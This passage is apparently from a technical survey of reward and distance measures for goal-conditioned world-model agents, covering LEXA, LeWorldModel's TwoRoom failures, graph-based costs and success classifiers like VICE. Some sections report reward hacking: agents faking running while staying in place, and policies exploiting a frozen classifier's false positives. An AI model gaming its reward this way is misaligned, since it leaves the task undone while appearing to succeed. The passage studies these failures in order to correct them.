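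A recent method keeps the idea of bisimulation without learning a metric. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train a latent to be sufficient for predicting the reward and the next latent. During training, a second network predicts the next latent from the full history of views and actions. If it does better than the dynamics model, which sees only the current latent and action, the latent has lost something relevant. The objective adds up, over time steps,

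log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t)

where q is the second network's prediction. Nothing in this objective penalises extra information, so the pressure to discard distractors comes from fixed noise added to latents of limited size.

The method, VIBES, achieved an average return of 701 on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite. HRSSM, another method based on bisimulation, scored 599, DreamerV3 scored 277, and DBC scored 68. Without the second network, VIBES only predicts rewards and next latents, and it still scored 606. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that prediction accounts for most of the benefit.

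Freed and colleagues also examined distances between the latents. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, they found each view's five nearest neighbours among views from other attempts. Only 8% of these neighbours had the same background as the original view, compared with 41% for DreamerV3 and about 1% for an encoder that ignores backgrounds. The neighbours had similar gripper and cube positions, which is the similarity a goal distance should measure.

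VIBES learns from a single reward and has to learn a new representation when the reward changes. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, its encoder grouped views that differed by a rotation of both the arm and the target, because the same movements solve the task from each view. If the goal image shows the arm reaching a target at the top, a view of the arm reaching a target on the right could then count as almost the same outcome.

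## Cosine distance against step counts in LEXA

Unlike a bisimulation metric, the number of steps from one view to another can be measured without a reward, because an agent can count steps in its own experience. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues compared step counts with ordinary latent similarity by building two versions of an agent, LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), with different rewards for reaching a goal image.

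LEXA's scores are now dated, but its step-count reward is still used. Duan, Mao and Zhu adopted it in *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (2024), as did Duan and colleagues in their 2026 method for drawing practice goals from demonstrations. In *Time-to-Goal* (2026), Yu and Ye trained a temporal distance on top of a frozen world model, which raised average planning success from 32.7% to 63.0%.

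### One world model, two policies

LEXA uses a recurrent world model, which carries information from one step to the next. An encoder turns each camera image into an embedding e_t, which the model combines with its previous state and the last action to produce a new state s_t. A decoder reconstructs the image from the state, so small objects have little effect on training here too. The model can also predict the next state without an image, so it can simulate long sequences of actions. LEXA trains two policies on these simulated sequences.

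The explorer looks for unfamiliar situations. Several small networks, each starting from different random weights, predict the next state, and the explorer's reward is their disagreement:

r = (1/N) Σ_n Var_k [f_k(s_t)]_n

Here f_k(s_t) is the prediction of network k, and n runs over the N coordinates of the state. The networks' predictions are similar for transitions they have trained on and differ for new ones. Because the explorer plans in imagination, it can seek out states the agent has never visited, while Skew-Fit samples its goals from a model of past images. During training, LEXA happened to reach test goals with several objects much more often than Skew-Fit did.

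The achiever, which is the goal-conditioned policy, trains in imagination on goal images drawn at random from everything the agent has seen. It doesn't need hindsight relabelling because the world model can generate new attempts at any goal. The two policies take turns in the real environment, and each collects half of the data.

### The two rewards

The first reward is the cosine similarity between the current state and the state s_g that the world model infers from the goal image:

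r = s_t · s_g / (||s_t|| ||s_g||)

The second comes from a network d that predicts how many steps separate two embeddings. It trains on pairs from the same imagined sequence, k steps apart:

d(ê_t, ê_{t+k}) ≈ k/H

H is the length of the imagined sequence, and ê is the image embedding predicted from the model's state. The reward is −d(ê_t, e_g), where e_g is the embedding of the goal image.

Pairs from one sequence are never more than H steps apart, so the network can't learn about distant images from them alone. Mendonca and colleagues therefore make 10% of the training pairs negative pairs, which combine images from different trajectories and are given the maximum label of 1. Some of these labels must be wrong, because two trajectories can pass through the same state. Because labels are capped at 1, goals 20 and 200 steps away should both get a distance of about 1 if H is 15. Far from the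 goal, the achiever has to rely on its value function, which estimates future rewards.

To see how the rewards can disagree, suppose a state has three coordinates, for the background, the arm and a small block. The goal is (1, 1, 0.2) and H is 15:

| Situation | State | Cosine reward | Steps left | Step-count reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm posed as in the picture, block not moved | (1, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 14 | −0.93 |
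| Block in place, arm elsewhere | (1, 0, 0.2) | 0.71 | 4 | −0.27 |

The first situation, in which the robot has done none of the work, is closer to the goal by cosine similarity, but the second is closer by step count because moving an empty arm takes only a few steps.

### A reversal between poses and objects

The benchmark has four simulated environments. One has a two-legged walker and another has a four-legged robot, and each has to reach 12 body poses, such as lying down or balancing. RoboBins has a robot arm, two bins and two blocks. RoboKitchen has a robot arm and objects such as a kettle, a light switch and a microwave, and some of its goal images require moving more than one object.

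Mendonca and colleagues judged success from the true state at the end of each attempt. A pose counted only if every joint was close enough, and a block had to be within 10 cm of its goal. In the kitchen, every object had to be in the right position, including those the robot should have left alone. The table shows average success rates, with three training runs per method. The last column is Dynamic Distance Learning (DDL), an earlier method that also learns to estimate step counts but has no separate explorer. For this comparison, it used LEXA's world model.

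| Environment | LEXA, cosine | LEXA, step count | DDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 73.1% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Quadruped | 56.1% | 31.4% | 22.5% |
| RoboBins | 45.8% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| RoboKitchen | 6.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% |

Cosine similarity leads by 25 to 36 percentage points when the robot is alone in the scene, but the step count leads by 24 to 31 points when there are objects to move. This reversal suggests that neither reward is simply easier to learn from, since such a reward should have led in both cases.

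The DDL column shows how much exploration contributes. DDL, which uses a step count but has no explorer, did about as well on the walker as LEXA's step count but half as well in RoboBins, and it solved none of the kitchen tasks. DDL also trains its distance on stored data instead of imagined data, but that change alone lowered LEXA's success in RoboBins only slightly.

### Does the arm explain it?

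Mendonca and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the robot controls directly. As in the example, policies trained with the cosine reward match the large, easily moved arm and ignore the objects, while a step count gives the arm little weight. When the goal is a body pose, the robot only has to match that pose, and visual similarity measures the match well.

The results for individual goals fit this only partly. In RoboBins, cosine similarity worked on the simple goals, and most of the gap came from the three goals that involve both blocks. A visible arm therefore doesn't always stop the agent from moving an object, possibly because a held block moves with the gripper, so copying the arm's pose also brings the block to its goal. With two blocks, the final arm pose can match the position of at most one. Liu and Ding's results hint that the arm's pose is informative when the object is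 held. In placement tasks that start with the object in the gripper, the rank correlation between DINOv3 feature distance and the object's true distance was 0.20 with the robot in the picture and 0.05 without it.

Within each environment, the comparison holds the architecture, the explorer's objective and the test goals fixed. Two other things still change along with the reward:

- **The input.** Cosine similarity compares whole model states, including the recurrent memory, while the step-count network sees only image embeddings. A cosine reward on embeddings would separate the two effects.
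- **The data.** The achiever collects half of the real experience. If its reward leads it to ignore objects, the world model also sees fewer objects move.

The kitchen has more objects than RoboBins, they are harder to see, and the robot is less likely to move them by chance. Mendonca and colleagues attribute the larger gap in the kitchen to the number and visibility of the objects, but the benchmark doesn't vary these factors separately.

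### Retests on recorded data

In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) removed the differences in exploration by training both versions of LEXA on fixed recordings of a million steps per environment. They used their own implementation of LEXA. Cosine similarity gave the best results in Reacher, where only the arm moves. It failed in three tasks with a cube, where the agent matched the arm's position in the goal image instead of the cube's. A lack of data on moving objects is unlikely to explain the failure, because the recordings came from an exploration method that seeks out object movement.

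Cosine similarity on a latent that represents only the object beat both versions of LEXA in all three cube tasks. This supports the explanation based on the arm, because the formula was the same but the arm no longer affected the similarity. However, the object latent had extra information, since its world model was trained on object masks and positions.

The step count also did poorly in these tests. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that it needs more data because it is a less informative signal. LEXA's advantage with objects may therefore depend on its ability to keep collecting experience.

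A separate experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of object size. A Dreamer agent, which uses the same type of world model as LEXA, had to reach a target drawn into the image. When the target was less than 5 pixels across, the model represented its position poorly and the agent struggled. A step-count network that uses embeddings from such a model would lack the same information, so changing the reward can't make up for what the world model fails to represent.

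Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FOUNDER*, also compared the two rewards on recorded data. Their method translates a text or video prompt into a goal state of a world model. They scored each task so that 0 is a random agent and 1 an expert. Averaged by type of task, the results with text prompts were:

| Tasks | Cosine | Step count |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (4 robots) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Walking and running (7 tasks) | 0.30 | 0.82 |
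| Flips (3 tasks) | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Kitchen (5 tasks) | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The rule that visual similarity suits scenes the agent controls directly did not hold for walking and running. Cosine similarity failed on these tasks even though the robots were alone in the scene. The agents learned to look as if they were running while staying almost in place, and their true performance fell as the cosine reward rose. A single goal state captures a pose much better than continuing movement.

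In these kitchen results, unlike LEXA's, cosine similarity did as well as the step count. The recordings included attempts by agents trained on the same tasks, so the new agent didn't have to discover how to open a microwave. This suggests that exploration caused part of the gap between the two distances in LEXA's kitchen results. The goals also differed. Ferraro and colleagues made their goal images by teleporting the cube to its destination, so the arm's pose in the image may have been unrelated to the task. A goal state derived from "opening the microwave" probably has the arm at the microwave door, where matching the arm's pose helps.

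A step count doesn't improve every method, either. When Wang, Yu and colleagues used one in GenRL, an earlier method that matches whole sequences of states, the average score barely changed (from 0.60 to 0.59).

### Whose steps the network counts

LEXA's network is trained on the achiever's imagined attempts, so it predicts how many steps the current policy takes. Bae, Park and Lee (2024), in *TLDR*, object that this number can be far above the minimum needed and can lead to poor behaviour. Mendonca and colleagues expect the estimate to approach that minimum as the policy improves, and they keep retraining the network on the latest attempts.

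Bae and colleagues instead train an encoder to push random pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping consecutive states at most 1 apart on average. If every step met this limit, two states with a five-step route between them could be at most 5 apart, whichever route the policy takes. With true states as input, a reward based on this distance helped a simulated ant cover more ground than a reward based on expected steps. In a kitchen, with camera images as input, the agent moved all six objects during training but had low success on test goals.

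The number of steps between two states can also depend on direction. Knocking a block into a bin can take fewer steps than lifting it out, but Euclidean distance is the same both ways. *METRA* (2023), which also builds step counts into a Euclidean latent space, lists this symmetry as a limitation. LEXA's network takes its two embeddings in order, so it can predict a different step count for each direction.

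### When visual similarity is the better reward

Cosine distance works better when the goal is a pose to hold and most of the difference from the goal image is in the robot's own body. Mendonca and colleagues attribute the step count's slower progress on poses to having to learn it from scratch, whereas cosine distance is available as soon as the world model is. Measuring distance in steps helps with objects but may also hurt with poses. Limbs move quickly, so a nearly correct pose is only a step or two from the correct one, but the benchmark requires every joint to be right.

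*FOUNDER* reports a similar result for a standing walker. Over whole attempts, the correlation with the true reward was 0.78 for cosine similarity and −0.11 for the step count. For a running walker, it was −0.19 for cosine similarity and 0.58 for the step count. Both agents nevertheless learned to stand almost perfectly, so a weak correlation over a set of attempts doesn't always prevent learning.

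Whether a distance measures visual similarity or step counts seems to matter more than whether it is cosine or Euclidean. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* compared cosine with squared Euclidean distance in 421 matched goal settings. Both were useful over the same range for four of five encoders, but squared Euclidean distance was useful over a shorter range for the fifth.

For a policy that maximises the reward, however, cosine similarity has a loophole because it ignores length. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) points out that an agent can stay near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny movement is enough to point in any goal's direction. Its remedy is to divide both vectors by the longer of the two lengths, m:

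r = (g/m) · (s/m)

In the earlier example with a goal at (4, 4), a state at (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 1. This correction lowers its score to 0.25, and only a state at the goal gets 1.

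## Why straight-line latent distance misleads far from the goal

In TwoRoom, a dot must move from one room to another through a doorway. The overhead image depends only on the dot's position, with no distractors, no robot arm and nothing out of sight. Most of the problems described so far can't arise here, but planning with latent distance still fails when the goal is far away.

### How LeWorldModel learns and plans

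LeWorldModel, the world model of Maes and colleagues, learns from recorded images and actions without any rewards. Its encoder turns each image into a latent z_t of 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates the next latent from recent latents and actions. Training minimises

||ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}||² + λ SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the prediction error. The second term, SIGReg, prevents collapse to a constant latent by pushing the latents Z in each batch towards a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. It projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each one are from a standard Gaussian. The weight λ is 0.1. Neither term measures how long it takes to get from one place to another.

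The planner uses CEM to minimize the squared Euclidean distance to the goal's latent, planning 25 actions ahead. In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel reached about 87% of goals 25 steps away, while the baselines, including DINO-WM, reached 97% to 100%. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple scene has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian, which may leave the latent space poorly structured.

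Distant goals are much harder to reach. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, noticed that the released code and the original paper's appendix describe different tests. The code places the goal 25 steps ahead and allows 50 actions, while the appendix places it 100 steps ahead and allows 150. The success rate with the released weights was 84% in the first test and 14% in the second. With Singh's reimplementation, it was 94% and 26%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, and the distant test uses an unusual sample because recorded episodes have at most 101 images, so only those in which the recording policy ran out of time are long enough.

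### Where the distance stops rising

Singh looked for the cause of this drop in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. The predictor was accurate enough, since its error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner uses predictions at most 25 steps ahead. Singh's probe showed that the latents also contained the dot's position.

The latent distance itself was the problem. Singh encoded images of the dot at recorded positions and compared 7,140 pairs:

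| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance rises mostly within the first 40 units from the goal. It is nearly flat from about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120, where moving away from the goal can lower the planner's cost. The planner's results fit this pattern. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the dot ended up farther from the goal than it started.

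Singh doesn't explain why the distance levels off, but the height of the plateau can be predicted from the regulariser's target. If each of the 192 coordinates has a variance of 1, two unrelated latents have an expected squared distance of 2 × 192 = 384, or a distance of about 19.6. In a true 192-dimensional Gaussian, about 95% of pairs would have a distance within 2 of 19.6. SIGReg therefore pushes most views to be about equally far apart. This doesn't explain why the distance falls again at the far end.

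### Changing only the cost

Singh then kept the encoder and predictor but tried two new planning costs. The first uses a linear probe to read a position from each of the two latents and measures the distance between those positions. The second is a small network that predicts how many steps separate two latents, much like the step count in LEXA. It learns from pairs of images in the same recorded episode, without position data.

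To see how each cost treats the wall, Singh compared pairs of positions that were equally far apart in a straight line, some in the same room and some on opposite sides. The third column divides the average cost across the wall by the average within a room:

| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Cost across the wall, relative to same room | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
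| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Predicted steps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The step count measures straight-line distance less well than the decoded positions do, but it includes the detour through the doorway. The difference between 88% and 98% is only five goals out of 50, so it is weaker evidence than the gap between latent distance and either alternative. With 50 actions instead of 150, the agent still reached 92% of distant goals using the step count, compared with 20% using latent distance.

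On the released weights, the order of the two new costs reversed. Decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but predicted steps raised it only to 34%. Singh attributes this to the step-predicting network being trained on latents of real images but applied to imagined latents during planning. On these weights, the network's average error was 10.4 steps for real latents and 18.0 for imagined ones.

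Also training the network on imagined latents cut the second error to 8.2 steps, and the 34% was measured after this correction. The network that reached 98% on Singh's own model had a larger average error, 12.9 steps, so average accuracy can't fully explain the poor result. CEM picks the candidates with the lowest cost, so a few serious underestimates may do damage that the average error doesn't reflect.

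### Better prediction, worse planning

Singh also compared four sets of trained weights, all with the original latent distance as the cost. The prediction error is relative to assuming that nothing moves:

| Model | One-step prediction error | Rank correlation of latent and true distance | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, run 2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Singh, run 0 | – | 0.85 | 66% |
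| Singh, corrected version | 0.12 | 0.45 | 26% |
| Released weights | 0.41 | 0.42 | 14% |

Across the four models, planning success rises with the rank correlation. The model that predicted worst planned best, but worse prediction didn't always go with better planning, since the released weights did worse than the corrected version at both. Each model comes from a single training run, and several settings changed together, including the action format. In the earlier reproduction, Singh had seen a 39-point planning advantage for goals in the same room become a 6-point disadvantage with different weights. Four models are therefore too few to establish a general rule.

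Good prediction doesn't guarantee a useful distance. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that two world models can predict equally well even when one goal is closer in the first model's latent space and another is closer in the second's. Suppose one goal differs from the current latent by (3, 0) and another by (0, 2), so the second is closer. If the encoder doubled the second coordinate and the predictor changed to match, the predictions would be just as exact, but the second goal would be 4 away and the first, still 3 away, would be closer.

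SIGReg rules out this particular change because it fixes the spread in every direction. The latent space can still bend in ways that preserve the Gaussian shape, and SIGReg doesn't use any information about the doorway.

Wu, Fan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models* that a planner can use latent distance that doesn't exactly match the number of steps, as long as moving forward along a shortest route never makes the goal appear farther away. In TwoRoom, latent distance can violate even this weaker condition.

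### False basins on a curved surface

You et al. mapped the planning cost by placing the dot at 1,882 positions and encoding each view. Every map had a basin of low cost around the goal, but there were also basins far from it. In every failed attempt, the dot got stuck in one region for the rest of the run. One attempt ended among the 3% of positions with the lowest cost, even though the goal was still 83 pixels away along the shortest route.

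They then reduced the latents to two dimensions. Three methods that rely on each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances on the resulting map and distances in the arena. Two methods that don't rely on neighbours, including one designed to preserve all straight-line distances, folded the rooms onto themselves, and their correlations were only 0.52 and 0.32.

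You and colleagues conclude that the latents probably lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the 192-dimensional space. As a simple example, suppose an encoder lays out a corridor along three quarters of a circle with radius 1, and the goal is at one end:

| Position in the corridor | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the way from the goal | 1.57 | 1.41 |
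| Two thirds of the way | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| Far end | 4.71 | 1.41 |

From the two-thirds point, an agent can reduce its straight-line distance to the goal by moving to the far end of the curve. Close to the goal, the curve is almost straight, so the straight-line distance is nearly equal to the distance along the curve.

### Shortest paths between known latents

The remedy is to measure distance along the surface. You and colleagues estimate it with a neighbourhood graph cost:

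1. Encode 5,000 random training images. Their latents v_1, v_2, … are the nodes of a graph.
2. Join two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the edge is the Euclidean distance between them.
3. If the graph is in several pieces, connect them across the shortest gaps.
4. Compute the length D_ij of the shortest path between every pair of nodes.
5. During planning, attach the predicted latent q and the goal latent g to their four nearest nodes.

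The cost is then

C(q, g) = min over i, j of [||q − v_i|| + D_ij + ||v_j − g||]

where i runs over the nodes attached to q and j over those attached to g. If q and g are very close, the cost is simply ||q − g||. "Very close" means that neither is farther from the other than from its own 15th-nearest node. The graph needs no actions, positions or step counts, and the encoder and predictor stay the same.

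The table shows success rates over 300 pairs of starts and goals per row. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to match a pose:

| Task | Steps to goal | Straight-line cost | Graph cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 91.4% | 99.8% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Reacher | 100 | 80.6% | 100% |
| Cube | 25 | 47.6% | 57.9% |
| Cube | 100 | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| Push-T | 25 | 90.6% | 91.2% |
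| Push-T | 100 | 12.8% | 27.9% |

Some of the graph cost's benefit could have come from its penalty on predicted latents that are far from all training latents, which might stop CEM from exploiting prediction errors. To test this, You and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the path lengths D_ij with straight-line distances. Success on the farthest TwoRoom goals fell from 94.6% to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from following the graph. Searching four times as many candidates with the straight-line cost raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on the farthest goals of any task.

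They also replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, which makes every prediction exact. For the farthest goals in one set of 100 pairs, the results were:

| Task | Straight line, learned | Straight line, exact | Graph, learned | Graph, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In TwoRoom, the straight-line cost succeeded slightly less often with exact predictions than with the learned predictor. With goals 25 steps away, it failed on 16 pairs when predictions were exact, including 11 that it had solved with the learned predictor. In those 11 failures, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where moving straight towards the goal first raised the true cost. Errors in the learned predictor may have hidden this rise and let the dot continue by luck.

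The graph can also fail, because a single wrong edge can create a shortcut through the wall. One graph, built for a model from another training run, had two such edges. The planner solved only 16% of the pairs whose shortest path used them, compared with 96% of the others. Halving the number of nodes or doubling the number of neighbours also produced such edges, and success on distant goals fell by more than 20 points. The method therefore depends on dense coverage of the places the agent might visit, which is easy to get in two small rooms.

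### Tasks with contact

The graph cost improved results on the cube task and Push-T but didn't come close to solving them, even with exact predictions. You and colleagues suggest contact is the reason. A gripper holding a cube can lift it and one a few millimetres away can't, but the two views look almost the same and may be neighbours in the graph. Like Euclidean distance, the graph cost is also the same in both directions.

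The latent's limited precision may add to the problem. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, tested LeWorldModel on a cube-stacking task in which the hand had to end within 2 cm of its goal. A linear probe could read the hand's position from the latent only to within about 3.2 cm. When they trained the latent to predict the hand's position, the error fell to 0.14 cm, but success didn't improve. Training on both the hand and the object raised success only from 30% to 35%, so most of the failures had a cause other than imprecision. Their study excludes tasks with walls.

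### Noise in the latent

In *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, Jang and Ryoo (2026) give a rival explanation for LeWorldModel's failures. Describing the dot's position in TwoRoom takes only a few of the 192 directions, but SIGReg requires the same variance in all of them. They argue that noise fills the rest, and that the straight-line distance gives this noise as much weight as the position.

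Their remedy is to keep only the directions that change predictably over time. Let z and z′ be consecutive latents, and suppose that z′ = Az plus independent noise with covariance Σ. SIGReg pushes the covariance of both latents towards the identity matrix I, so I = AAᵀ + Σ, which gives

Σ = I − AAᵀ

Fitting the matrix A therefore also reveals how noisy each direction is. If a coordinate keeps 99% of its value from one step to the next, its noise variance is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. If it keeps only 10%, the noise variance is 0.99, and its current value reveals almost nothing about the next one. Jang and Ryoo restrict A so that the same directions are the most predictable over any number of steps. The planning cost is then the Euclidean distance along the k least noisy directions:

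C_k = ||U_kᵀ(ẑ_H − z_g)||

where the columns of U_k are those directions. They choose k for each task on a separate set of attempts.

With goals 50 steps away, this raised success from 60% to 97% in TwoRoom and from 42% to 97% in PointMaze, a U-shaped maze. Random directions gave no comparable gain. Success improved little in Reacher, Push-T or the cube task, possibly because a direction can be noisy by this measure and still matter to the task. In the cube task, the 32 most predictable directions encoded the cube's horizontal position almost perfectly but nothing about its height or the gripper.

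Jang and Ryoo also trained TwoRoom models with other ways of preventing collapse. The projection worked well with two other regularisers, but it made no difference to a model without one, whose success rate stayed at 52%. This shows that the method relies on the structure a regulariser creates, and that straight-line distance can fail even without SIGReg. We can't tell from the 52% how much harm the regulariser does, because Jang and Ryoo had tuned the models to similar success rates before applying the projection.

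### Training outwards from the goal

Mylonas and Spyropoulos use the part of the distance that already works. Their small adapter transforms frozen I-JEPA features before the planner compares them, and it learns from the planner's own attempts. At first, every attempt starts close to the goal, where the raw distance is reliable enough for most of them to succeed. A view from late in a successful attempt should be closer to the goal than an earlier one, so for an earlier view e, a later view l and a goal g, training minimises

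max(0, m + c(l, g) − c(e, g))

where c is the adapted cost and m is a margin. The starting positions then move outwards in stages, and the adapter from each stage guides the planner in the next. Failed attempts contribute too, with views ranked by how closely they resemble those on successful routes.

In DotWall, another task with two rooms and a doorway, the adapter raised success from 54% to 98% on goals it had not trained on. Almost all of the gain came from goals in the other room, where success rose from 6 to 24 out of 25 attempts. In PointMaze, overall success rose from 82% to 96%.

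Mylonas and Spyropoulos then moved the wall and the doorway without retraining. For pairs of positions across the wall from the goal, the raw cost ranked the one with the shorter route as closer 48.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The adapted cost did so 77.1% of the time. They didn't test planning in these new layouts.

The method requires a way to detect success and to start attempts anywhere. DotWall alone took 6,121 attempts. The number of starting positions grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, so a scene with several movable objects could need far more attempts.

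### Retraining the encoder

Other methods change the latent space itself. Temporal straightening trains the encoder and predictor so that feasible latent trajectories are straighter, which brings straight-line distance closer to distance along the route. LeWorldModel's latent trajectories also became straighter during training on Push-T, although its objective has no term that encourages this.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two training signals to LeWorldModel. The model learns to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, and a small network learns whether one latent can be reached from another within a given number of steps. In Wall, another task with an obstacle, success rose from 52.8% to 74.8% with the original latent distance, and to 83.6% in the main test, where the planner could also use the reachability network. Success in TwoRoom rose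 from 88.8% to 98.0%, but success in Push-T didn't improve.

### How the explanations fit together

In TwoRoom, the curved surface and the noise may be two descriptions of the same thing. The view depends only on the dot's position, so every latent coordinate is a function of position and none of the variation is random. A coordinate that changes rapidly from place to place still counts as noise in Jang and Ryoo's linear model, which doesn't include the actions. Such coordinates also make the surface bend sharply, so removing them would flatten it. This could explain why straight-line distance works well after the projection. Measuring how strongly the surface curves before and after the projection would test this.

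SIGReg can't be the only cause, because the same problem appeared in DotWall with I-JEPA features, which are trained differently. In each case, the training objective contains nothing about the route between two views.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* offers a third explanation, that the goal lies beyond the end of the imagined plan. Its tests cover 16 simulated manipulation tasks. One setup took the encoder out of planning by using the real simulator as the predictor and the true distances of the hand and objects as the cost. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps ahead while the plan stayed at five steps. Many tasks need a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before a grasp, and a short plan may end before the detour reduces the distance to the goal.

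A short planning horizon makes a bad distance more harmful, but it doesn't explain all the failures in TwoRoom. Planning with the graph cost reached nearly all goals 75 steps away, even with plans of only 25 steps. In Jang and Ryoo's test, the plans were long enough to reach the goal, but planning with the straight-line cost still failed 40% of the time.

The evidence for particular remedies comes mostly from toy environments. TwoRoom, DotWall and PointMaze each show a single moving point from above, and the new costs produced their largest gains in these tasks. You et al. took starts and goals from episodes used to train the world model, so the graph cost remains untested in unfamiliar scenes.

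The evidence that the distance fails far from the goal is broader. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* also examined 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm. Its world models reliably ranked the recorded actions above random ones only when the target was at most five recorded steps ahead, and with some encoders they failed to do so even at one step. No robot carried out plans made with these models, so the recordings can't show how often the arm would have failed.

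## Success classifiers trained on example outcomes

A single goal image doesn't show which of its details matter, but several images of successful outcomes can. For example, if a puck is on its target in every image while the robot arm's position and the lighting vary, a model can learn that only the puck's position matters.

A success classifier learns from example outcomes to estimate the probability that an image shows the completed task. This probability, or its logarithm, replaces latent distance as the reward or planning cost.

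### What the extra pictures add

Suppose the latent space has one coordinate each for the puck, the arm and the light. A single goal image lies at (0, 0, 0). Across many success examples, the puck coordinate stays near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the arm and light coordinates vary with a standard deviation of 1. In an equal number of failures, all three coordinates vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

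If these distributions are Gaussian, the best classifier compares how probable a view is among the successes and among the failures. The arm and the light vary equally in both sets, so they cancel. The odds of success depend only on the puck coordinate p:

odds = 10 · exp(−49.5p²)

| View | Latent | Distance to the goal image | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: puck on the mark, arm and light different | (0, 1.5, 1) | 1.80 | 0.91 |
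| B: puck slightly off, arm and light as pictured | (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C: puck far off, arm and light as pictured | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | about 0 |

By distance, the only view that shows the task done comes last. The classifier puts it first.

### How a policy fools a plain classifier

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Collect images of success (y = 1) and failure (y = 0).
2. Train a network p(s) to minimise the cross-entropy −y log p(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(s)).
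3. Freeze the network and train a policy with log p(s) as the reward.

The problem arises in the third step, because the network is reliable only for views like those in its training set, and a policy trained to maximize reward will also reach other views. A classifier that wrongly accepted only one unfamiliar view in 1,000 would do very well on a test, but a policy that found such a view and stayed there would collect the full reward without doing the task. Singh, Yang and colleagues argue in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) that ruling this out in advance would require examples of failure from the whole state space.

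### Training against the agent's own views

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), take the failures from the agent's own experience and keep updating the classifier:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator to tell the success examples from these records.
3. Update the policy with a reward computed from the discriminator, then repeat.

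The discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of the action and p is the learned part, which stands for success. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a|s). The second term encourages varied actions.

If the policy finds a view that the discriminator wrongly scores as a success, that view joins the next batch of negatives and its score drops. Views of real successes join the negatives too, but they also resemble the positives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an ordinary discriminator gives 0.5 to a view that is equally common in both sets and 0 to one that appears only among the negatives.

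VICE also lets the user choose whether the agent should aim to succeed at every step or at least once. If the probability of success is 0.2 at the current step and 0.5 at the next, which is the last, the first objective gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. In a test where a simulated robot had to run to a target, its average distance from the target was about the same under both objectives, but its closest point was much nearer under the second (0.97 against 2.01).

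The next table shows final distances to the goal when success was required at every step. The plain classifier learned from success examples and states visited by a random policy. The last column shows results for an agent that received the true success signal.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Plain classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
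| Four-legged "ant", from true states | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing, from images and joint readings | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant's goal was 3 metres from its start, so the ant barely moved when trained with the plain classifier. VICE outperformed the true signal on two tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to VICE's probabilities, which give the agent partial credit before it succeeds. In the maze, the difference between VICE and the plain classifier is small compared with the variation between runs.

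### Asking a person about chosen frames

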